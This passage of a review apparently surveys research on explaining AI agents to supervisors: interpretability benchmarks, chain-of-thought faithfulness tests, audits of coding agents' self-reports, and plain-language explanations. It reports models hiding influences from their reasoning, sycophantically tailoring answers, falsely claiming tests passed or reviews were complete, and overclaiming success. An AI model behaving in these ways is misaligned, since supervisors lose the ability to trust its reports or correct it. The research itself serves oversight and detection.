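The studies so far looked for plans that the researchers had good reason to expect. In *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), the task was instead to discover an unknown rule. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation that mentioned only irrelevant facts.

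A stronger language model then tried to work out each rule from ten of the model's decisions, usually with the help of one extra source of information. Another model applied the proposed rule to 90 new cases. The average accuracy was as follows:

| Extra information | Model trained without explanations | Model explains correctly | Model explains misleadingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
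| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradients measure how much a tiny change in each part of the input would change the answer, and relevance patching refines this method. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a large set of features that researchers can try to name, and circuit tracing maps how such features affect one another. Only the two gradient-based methods consistently helped, and by just a few percentage points. When a model's own explanation was correct, reading it worked at least as well as any tool.

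Zhong and colleagues found that most of the tools didn't help because the tools' output mainly reflected which facts were in the input, not which of them affected the decision. Relevance patching identified the relevant facts better than its accuracy suggests, but the exact thresholds in a rule were still hard to find. With four relevant facts, every method scored close to 60 per cent. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods and gained only one or two points.

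The rules in this benchmark are artificial and the models have only two billion weights, so the tools might rank differently with other rules or models. Auditing a real agent is also harder, because the agent's rule may not be a short list of conditions.

### Putting activations into words

Even an accurate list of features or gradients is hard for an untrained person to use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of earlier tools are still complex, and introduces a method that produces ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works.

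The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One turns a set of activations, h, into a written description. The other reconstructs the activations from that description alone, giving ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the error ‖h − ĥ‖². If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. After training, the reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

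When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then converted both versions back into activations. When they steered the model using the difference between the two, "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

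The researchers also used the method to check Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In a separate test, AI auditors investigating a deliberately misaligned model found the cause of its behaviour more often when they had these descriptions.

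However, the descriptions often contain false details. A description of a passage about a royal dynasty might mention a king who isn't in the passage. The training objective rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, whether or not they are true. The researchers therefore look for general themes, put more trust in claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring points in a passage, and confirm their conclusions by other means. These checks are practical for an engineer investigating a fault but take too long for a supervisor who has a few seconds to approve an action.

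### What a supervisor could use

The Sokoban results show that a plan stored in a deep network isn't unreadable in principle. But researchers have recovered much smaller parts of plans from larger networks:

| Network | Number of weights | What researchers recovered | What they had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | 1.29 million | Routes up to about 50 steps long, and part of the method for building them | Two questions about every square, or a manual inspection of 96 channels |
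| Chess network | 109 million | Some later moves in difficult positions | Puzzles with a known solution |
| Open language models | 1 to 32 billion | A rhyme or a noun | Many example lines or questions for each rhyme or noun |

Size is probably not the only reason. The Sokoban and chess networks keep separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look and what to look for. An agent that edits software has no such board, and its plan may include steps that nobody has thought to train a probe for.

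A trained linear probe takes very little computation to run. A program could use one to draw a Sokoban agent's intended route on the screen during play, and a supervisor who knows nothing about networks could stop the agent before it pushed a box into a corner. The drawing would show where the agent was going to push the box, but not why it had rejected another route. A planner's model contains the preconditions and effects needed to explain that, but researchers had to study the Sokoban network's filters to find the equivalent.

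When the agent is a language model, written descriptions of its activations remove the need to choose questions in advance, but producing them takes far more computation. A model as large as the agent has to write several sentences about the activations at a single point in the text, and a long run contains many thousands of points.

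## Whether an agent's own account of its actions can be believed

A language-model agent also describes its own work in plain English, and its supervisor may read nothing else. How well this text explains the agent's actions depends partly on when the agent wrote it.

### Plans, reasoning and reports

Suppose a language model controls the Fetch robot. Its stated plan, written before it starts, might be to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive to location 2 and put the block down. In its chain of thought, just before tucking the arm, it might reason that the arm is sticking out and that driving like this is risky. Its self-report afterwards might be that it delivered the block safely.

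| Text | What a supervisor hopes to learn from it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | What the agent will do | Compare it with the actions that follow |
| Chain of thought | Why the agent does it | Change the situation or the reasoning and see what else changes |
| Self-report | What the agent did and achieved | Compare it with the log of tool calls |

An agent's chain of thought comes before its action, so it may help produce that action. A plan can also help, because the model usually rereads it before each step. A self-report is written after the actions it describes, so it can't have caused them, though it can still be accurate.

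The software that runs the agent records each tool call in a log, which makes reports fairly easy to check. No log records why the model made a call, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the action. (Some use the word differently. For Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, reasoning is faithful if the available evidence supports each step.)

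### Planting a clue

Some experiments add something that should influence the model and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it.

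Anthropic later ran a version of this test on its own models. The researchers asked questions that were too hard for the model and added a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought it was A. If the model then answered correctly, it had presumably used the clue, so its chain of thought should have mentioned it, but often it didn't. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, reports this problem in models trained to reason at length before answering. Such models may still be an improvement on models without this training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study in which three of them were substantially more faithful, although that study used only one kind of clue and one set of exam questions.

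### When the model has to work the clue out

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to this research in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggested thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can adopt a professor's opinion without writing anything down, so there is no strong reason to expect the opinion to appear in the text. But if a clue takes several steps to work out, the model needs the scratchpad, so the steps should be visible there.

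To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email contains a riddle about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8 inches. A second email mentions that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and then add 4 to get 15.

METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness, counting a chain of thought as faithful if the model either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. If the clue was "7 + 8 * 2", a model could write that it saw the numbers in a dream and still pass, as long as it did the arithmetic in the text.

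METR found that only three of the 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without a chain of thought plausibly failed the relaxed test. It also had another language model read the reasoning without seeing any clue. This detector recognised 99.3 per cent of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the runs without a clue. The detector did almost as well on clues so easy that the models didn't need to reason about them.

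These figures may make the models seem more open about their reasoning than they usually are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on them. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

Both sides agree that models leave things out of the text, and they disagree mainly about its purpose. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating a chain of thought as an explanation. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. METR's results don't support that practice. A detector can catch the model that attributes its answer to a dream, because the arithmetic shows otherwise. But a supervisor who asked where the answer came from and believed the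 text would be misled.

### Clues that arrive through tools

In most of these tests the clue is in the user's message, whereas an agent gets much of its information from files, emails and web pages that it opens with tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this matters. In one scenario, the model is asked about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and also sees evidence of the user's politics. The evidence appears, with identical wording, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. In both places, it is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

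The researchers counted how often an answer took the user's side, and how often the chain of thought then mentioned a decision to tailor the answer. From these they calculated how often models tailored an answer without mentioning it:

unmentioned tailoring = (share of answers on the user's side) × (1 − share of those with a mention)

If half of the answers take the user's side and the reasoning mentions tailoring in 60 per cent of those, then 20 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) take the user's side with no mention of tailoring in the reasoning.

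All 15 models mentioned tailoring their answers to the user's views less often when the evidence of those views came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the user's views. When the models were instructed to say how each source had shaped the answer, the gap between tools and messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about evidence in the user's message.

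A second model then tried to spot tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it would rank them correctly about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer helped by one or two percentage points when the evidence was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool.

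This is far worse than METR's detector, probably because taking someone's side requires no calculation, so the model can do it without writing anything down. A supervisor can therefore expect a chain of thought to reveal more when the agent has to solve a hard problem than when something in its inputs biases its judgement. Gema and colleagues measured what the text mentioned, not whether the text affected the answer.

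### Changing the reasoning

To find out whether the text affects the answer, researchers can edit it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made four kinds of change to a language model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions:

- They cut it short, to see whether the model had already settled on its answer.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
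- They reworded it, in case the phrasing carried hidden information.
- They replaced it with dots, in case the model only needed more time to compute.

One question said that 30 per cent of an imaginary population own a television, and that 24 per cent of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model arrived at 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

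The reasoning mattered more on some tasks than on others. Cutting it short changed fewer than 10 per cent of answers on three sets of science questions, but more than 60 per cent on algebra problems. The model got 96 per cent of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while on the algebra problems reasoning raised its score from 28 to 43 per cent. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't help, and rewording it made little difference. Larger models tended to rely on their reasoning less, perhaps because they could answer more questions without it.

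Testing whether a model's stated reasoning changes its answer does not fully show whether that reasoning is accurate and complete. A model may reach its answer before writing out its reasoning and still describe its reasons accurately, and reasoning that changes the answer may still omit other influences on it.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) applied similar tests to agents that run on two small language models. The agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages say that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from everything that has happened so far. When one model didn't reason, 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete something targeted a locked file. Reasoning reduced this to about 2 per cent, and dots again didn't reproduce the benefit.

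The agent also received reasoning written for a slightly different history, in which one file's lock had the opposite value. It acted on this reasoning even though the reasoning contradicted its actual history. So in this task, the written reasoning helps produce the action.

Old reasoning can also mislead the agent itself. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, but the file was later locked. The same model still moved the file 31 times when it didn't reason again, and 21 times when it did.

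### Stating a rule and breaking it

An agent may act on its conclusion even when the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons it gave. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) used simulated poker games to separate the step from reasons to conclusion from the step from conclusion to action. When the models had to write their decision on a labelled line, their action differed from it in only 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of cases. When a program instead looked for the decision in the models' free text, the measured rate for two of the models was 22 to 26 per cent. Most of that was measurement error, because the text often mentioned several possible moves.

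The weaker step was from the reasons to the decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42 per cent and the price of staying in at 16.7 per cent of the pot. It correctly restated its instructions to raise if the first figure exceeded the second by more than 5 points. It then called instead of raising, saying its hand was marginal. About a third of the mistakes that Wang could classify were of this kind, and nearly all of them were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut their frequency from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

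A supervisor could predict this agent's next move more reliably from its stated decision than from its stated rule, even though the rule was the part that looked like an explanation.

### Using a model's explanation to predict it

Planted clues have become less useful as a test because newer models seldom fall for them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer then predicts its decision about a patient who differs in one or two details. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

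gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they deliver 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 0.3.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The observers were five other language models. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle against taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.

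The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 0.359 to 0.317. So a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack, but most of the benefit came from reasons another capable model could have supplied.

The benefit was smaller for people. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but some led people to abandon a correct guess. For example, one explanation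 compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred how the model would judge police officers. The study was small, but if its result holds more widely, explanations can make people much more confident in their predictions but only slightly more accurate.

### What 5,851 coding sessions left out of their reports

Supervisors who read a self-report often only want to know what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares reports with logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. A language model extracted the steps from each stated plan and the claims from each final report. Programs then sorted the steps, claims and logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

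The researchers matched each claim to at most one action and calculated the share of actions that the report left out:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log)

The average omission score was 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report only four claims, and a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The matching rule also keeps the score high because each claim can match only one action. "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as a reference to one edit, and four claims can match at most 7 per cent of 59 actions. A high omission score therefore doesn't show that an agent hid anything, or even that it left out anything important.

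In a second measurement, a language model read only the report and listed the actions the report implied. The researchers compared this list with the log by type and number of actions, using a score that penalises both missing and invented actions. The average score was 0.20 out of 1, so a reader can learn little about the process from the report, though a supervisor may not need to know details such as how many files the agent opened.

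Both scores were similar whether or not the session had gone well. When developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the report was only 1.6 percentage points higher.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents dropped about 28 per cent of their planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the report then followed the plan or the log. They measured how far the agent had departed from its plan as

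divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the same order) / (planned steps)

and then calculated

drift = (share of the report that fits the plan) − (share of the report that fits the log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so the divergence is one third. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the drift is 0.5.

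In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But drift rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports fitted the log better when agents followed their plans, but tended to fit the abandoned plan better when agents departed furthest from it.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, whatever fits the plan must also fit the log, so the drift can't be above zero. The programs also sorted plans and reports by their wording but the log by the tools used, which could make plans and reports look more alike than they are. Neither point fully explains why reports would favour the plan when the agent had abandoned it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the model may be trained towards coherent stories or may use the plan as an outline for its summary, but they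 can't tell from their data. The measure compares sequences of action types, so it doesn't show that the reports were false.

### Why the study gives no rate of false claims

The researchers did try to measure false claims. A language model judged whether anything in the log supported each claim. To check its judgements, they assessed 99 claims by hand:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
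|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human agreed on only 55 of the 99 claims, little better than chance given how often each answered "supported". The model judged the agent's claims to be supported far too often. Because agreement was so poor, the researchers drew no conclusion from the model's finding that 35.3 per cent of all claims were unsupported. The hand-checked sample can't provide an overall rate either, because they deliberately drew it from each of the model's verdict categories. For these reasons, and because an unsupported claim may still be true, the study gives no rate of false claims.

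Agents sometimes report actions that their logs don't support. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a command that only displays the current status.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured such claims more directly in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions by hand and found that 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. Many such claims accompany real work. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository.

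Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim with the log. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same language model caught only 60 per cent when simply prompted to look for them.

Brevity is a weaker excuse for leaving out gaps when someone has asked the agent what it covered. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and asked them to describe the scope of their review. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as reading it. In about half of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another quarter it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review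 missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file.

An agent's admissions of failure may be more reliable than its claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the log, and all nine claimed success. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the log. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to check claims of success first.

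### How a planner's account differs

When Fetch runs on a classical planner, a program computes the reason for the tuck from the plan and the model that produced it. If the model requires a tucked hand for moving, the planner can't return a plan in which the robot moves with its arm out, whereas the poker agent stated a rule and then broke it. An engineer can also test whether the precondition mattered by deleting it and running the planner again, without planting clues.

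However, the planner's advantage is limited to the plan. If the gripper slips and the block falls on the way, the plan still ends with the block at location 2, and only sensor readings or a log can show that the block fell. A supervisor needs such a record for either kind of agent.

A program could also write part of a language-model agent's report by listing the edited files and the commands from the log. In the session where the agent claimed that all tests had passed, this list would have shown that it never ran them, though not why.

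## Explanations in everyday language for people without training

A list of edited files and commands is accurate, but a supervisor who has never used a command line can't do much with it. Causal links, correction sets and decision trees have the same drawback. To reach people without training, a program has to turn this information into ordinary sentences, and it can do so in three ways:

- It can fill in a template, a sentence with gaps that an engineer wrote beforehand, using a formal result such as a causal link.
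- It can pass the formal result to a language model for translation.
- It can give a language model a record of what the agent did and let the model compose a reason.

Suppose a supervisor asks why the Fetch robot tucked its arm. The answers might look like this:

| Method | What the program starts from | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The causal link from the tuck to the move | The robot did "tuck" because "move" requires "hand tucked". |
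| Translation | The same causal link | It can't drive with its arm out, so it folded its arm first. |
| Free composition | A recording of the robot picking up a block, tucking its arm and driving off | It folded its arm to keep the block safe on the way. |

The template is clumsy, but it can't depart from the planning model. The translation reads better, although "folded its arm" omits that tucking also lowers the torso. The composed answer is sensible, but it refers to keeping the block safe, which isn't in the planning model.

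Two of these methods are older than today's language models. In 2016, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso had a mobile robot describe the routes it had driven in as much detail as the listener wanted. In 2019, Ehsan and colleagues recorded people explaining their moves aloud while playing the video game Frogger, then trained a network to produce similar remarks for an agent playing the same game. The remarks sounded human because the network had learned from people, but those people were explaining their own moves rather than the agent's.

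### What plain words hide

Everyday language helps people without training because they already know it. A parent planning an afternoon can act on "you'd need to cancel the sports match" without learning what a correction set is. People can also ask follow-up questions in their own words, which a printed list of causal links doesn't allow.

However, translating a specification into plain words removes only the notation. People in the capture-the-flag experiment judged specifications no more accurately in English than as formulas, because the hard part was working out what the conditions allowed.

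Everyday words can also be vague where the formal terms were exact. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot and a human worker inspecting metal cases for computer drives. In its example explanation, Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y, with costs of 0 and 3. Cost here means the number of times the robot was unsure about a case and left it for the human to check, but most readers would think of money.

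Even a word as simple as "can" may be misunderstood. Suppose the parent's plan includes the match, and the parent asks "Can I cook dinner?" Fouilhé and colleagues' system interprets this as "Can I cook dinner without giving up anything already in the plan?" and answers no. They chose this interpretation because human planners had answered such questions the same way. But a parent who takes the answer literally won't realise that dinner is possible without the match.

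Both problems have remedies. An engineer can give the language model a definition of cost, much as a dictionary of object names helped the assistive robot that Besch and colleagues tested. The parent can ask how to find time for dinner and will then hear about the match, but this works only if the parent suspects there is more to ask.

Invented content is harder to deal with because it can be perfectly clear. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot guide dog that speaks messages of up to eight words. In one version, the language model received a list of nearby obstacles but not the robot's route. One of its messages mentioned chairs far off to the left and added "Continue forward safely." A blind person holding the harness couldn't have known that the model had no route to base this advice on.

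Whether everyday language can serve untrained supervisors therefore depends on whether they understand the text, whether it matches the formal result or the agent's behaviour, whether they notice when it doesn't, and whether they make better decisions with it than without it. Researchers have to measure these separately, because a person may understand an explanation that is false, or receive a correct one that doesn't help them decide.

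### Templates and chat in one planning task

Fouilhé and colleagues compared templates with translation by a language model. Their chat system answers a question in four steps:

1. A language model works out which of six types of question the user has asked, and about which goals. For example, it interprets "Do I have the time to buy shoes" as asking whether shopping is possible.
2. The interface shows the user how it has understood the question.
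3. A conventional program computes which goals conflict and what the user could give up.
4. A language model puts the result into words.

The 131 participants, recruited online, planned a family's afternoon. There were 19 possible activities, each worth one to three points, and 224 conflicts between them. Participants had 15 minutes to find the combination worth the most points, and earned a bonus for coming close to the maximum of 27. Sixty-six used the chat system, while the other 65 chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates.

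| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores did not differ significantly, but people rated the chat system as significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions with it, though a single chat question could cover several. For example, asking whether any other activities would fit made the program check every remaining activity. The 11.4 questions amounted to 41.7 such checks.

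The chat system also suggested questions and could summarise its answers, whereas the templates listed every conflict that applied. Its higher ratings may be due to the suggestions or the shorter answers rather than the wording. The study included no group without explanations, because an earlier study had found that explanations of goal conflicts helped people with this kind of task.

In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.33), but this was not true in the template group. Keenness alone seems unlikely to explain the chat result, because keener participants should have asked more questions and scored higher with templates too.

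Participants saw which activities fitted together, but not the plans themselves. The study therefore tested whether explanations help people choose goals, not whether people can follow a sequence of actions and see why each one is there, as someone supervising Fetch would need to do.

### Checking the translation

Fouilhé and colleagues checked by hand how well the chat system had understood 100 of the questions people asked it. It had identified both the type of question and the goals correctly in 91. In most of the other nine, it either asked for clarification unnecessarily or mistook a new question for a follow-up. The second error is more worrying, because the language model then answers without a new result from the conventional program.

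They did not measure how often the answers were correct. An answer may summarise dozens of conflicts, and it is hard to define when such a summary is correct. Users can catch a misunderstood question in step 2, but they have no similar way to catch a mistranslated answer.

The researchers also switched off the part of the system that lets users add goals in their own words, so that everyone would have the same task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested how well language models translate such goals for a planner, using goals for testing video games. The models were usually correct, but some made subtle mistakes, including false positives and syntax errors. A syntax error is fairly harmless because the planner will reject the goal. If the goal is well formed but wrong, the planner will return a valid plan for something the user didn't want, and any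 explanation of that plan will be in terms of the wrong goal.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tried to measure whether their translations into everyday language kept the meaning. Their robot stores its experiences in an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms relate. A template program uses these records to write a comparison of any two past runs of the inspection task. The comparisons are accurate but long, averaging 1,789 words at the most detailed setting, or about 12 minutes of listening. A language model cut this to 132 words, or less than a minute, and the score on a standard readability formula improved from 48 to 85.

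To check the meaning, they counted how often each word appeared in the original and in the translation, ignoring common words such as "and". If *a* and *b* are the two lists of counts, the similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two texts score 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. The average at the most detailed setting was 0.79. The formula ignores word order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" would score 1 even though they contradict each other. A high score therefore shows that the two texts are about the same things, but the translation could still be wrong.

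The researchers also read through the explanations to look for unexpected formats or content. They found one that was 941 words long and harder to read than the original, and they recommend that anyone who uses the method inspect its output. They did not test the method on users.

For short formal results, a program could make a stricter check by translating the sentence back into a causal link or a list of conflicts and comparing it with the original. This would catch a sentence that swaps Plan X and Plan Y, but not a word such as "cheaper" that has one meaning in the program and another for the reader.

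### When people don't know what to ask

Many people don't know what to ask, even when they can use everyday language. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, people without training often struggled to put questions into words. They asked a narrow range of questions and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) raise the same concern about chat systems that explain predictions, because these systems rely on users knowing which questions to ask.

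Fouilhé and colleagues therefore added a question suggester. Each time the user tries a new combination of activities, a language model proposes one to three questions, which appear as buttons above the text box. The model bases the questions on which goals the current plan does and doesn't achieve and on what the user has already asked. In the main study, 61.7 per cent of the chat group's questions came from these buttons.

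Suggested questions also influence what people find out. The chat group asked "can I" questions far more than any other type, probably because the suggester so often proposed asking whether any other goals would fit. That question is useful to someone trying to score points, but a supervisor looking for a harmful step needs different ones. This suggester couldn't have proposed a question about a particular action because it never received the plan.

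For a planner, an engineer could write a program that offers the supervisor relevant questions at each step, based on the six that Fox and colleagues listed. When a robot tucks its arm, the supervisor would see "Why did it tuck its arm?" beside that step, without having to think of the question. The program might still offer no question about an unusual danger.

### Reasons composed from behaviour

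A learned policy often provides no formal result to translate into everyday language. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) creates one by using DAgger to train a decision tree that imitates the policy. When someone asks about an action, a program finds the path through the tree that leads to it and lists the conditions along that path. A language model then uses this list and a description of the task to write an explanation.

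The method was tested on a simulated search-and-rescue team, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed set strategies, such as clearing rubble as soon as possible or exploring every room first. If the path contains only questions about which rooms the agent has explored, the language model can infer that the agent is exploring and ignoring the rubble it can see.

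The most revealing test used situations where both strategies lead to the same next move. A human expert judged whether explanations by GPT-4 identified the agent's actual strategy:

| What GPT-4 received | Agent clears rubble first | Agent explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of the agent's states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| No information about the agent's past behaviour | 70% | 0% |

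Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent would clear rubble first, perhaps because that seems natural in a rescue. Its explanations were therefore often right when the agent did so and always wrong when it didn't. Even examples of the agent's behaviour didn't correct the assumption. A composed explanation can thus be wrong but plausible, because the language model gives the reason a sensible agent would have had.

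Zhang and colleagues then recruited 29 people. Each watched part of a run and predicted the agent's next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from the decision-path method, GPT-4 given only examples of behaviour, a template that put the decision path into words, or a human expert.

With the decision-path explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with explanations from examples of behaviour, and 18 times as high as with the template. The decision-path and expert explanations did not differ significantly. These ratios suggest that people predicted less accurately with the template or the explanations from examples than with no explanation, though the researchers don't report a test of this.

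Templates did much worse here than in the afternoon-planning study, probably because of what went into them. In that study they listed conflicting activities, which directly answered the parent's question. Here they listed the conditions in a decision path, which were about rooms and rubble, so readers still had to work out what the agent was trying to do. The language model's explanations spared readers that step by interpreting the conditions for them.

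However, the language model works only from the tree, which is a copy of the policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that their explanations match the policy's actual decision-making, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. Their explanations were useful for predicting the next move in a grid, though the participants were university students. The method also requires inputs that a decision tree can test, which rules out raw camera images.

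### Would people notice an invented detail?

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark any false information or illogical reasoning in the explanations. They found no significant relationship between these marks and the content that was actually invented, and concluded that people can't reliably detect invented content.

The data are too imprecise to show whether people are fairly good at spotting invented content or no good at all. The odds of a mark were 1.6 times as high when an explanation contained invented content, but the standard error implies a 95 per cent range from roughly 0.3 to 10. Until a larger study narrows that range, developers shouldn't rely on users to catch inventions.

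Invented details in the explanations had no significant effect on people's predictions. Some of these details are harmless, such as a wrong room number in an explanation that gets the strategy right. People did not significantly prefer the decision-path explanations to those from examples of behaviour, although the latter led to far worse predictions. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but had still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

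In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) found a similar gap between preference and performance for summaries of whole policies. Their agents move around a small grid, where the main task is to find a key and unlock a door. A program describes what the agent saw and did in 50 runs, using fixed phrases such as "turn left". GPT-4 Turbo reads all the descriptions and writes a summary of how the agent tends to behave.

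Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two minutes of video of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. By the same scoring, the students agreed with 82 per cent of the points in the language model's summaries. The other 18 per cent weren't necessarily false, because the students had seen far less of the agents' behaviour than the model's record covered. But none of the students accepted the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls". The record contained only what was in view and what the agent did, so it couldn't show what the agent was checking for.

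In a separate study, 192 people compared these text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos of important moments, and 75.5 per cent preferred the text. Each person then had to match three summaries, either all text or all video, to clips of the agents they summarised. Neither format led to significantly more correct matches for any agent, but people who had read the text were significantly more confident about an agent that could see only the squares around it.

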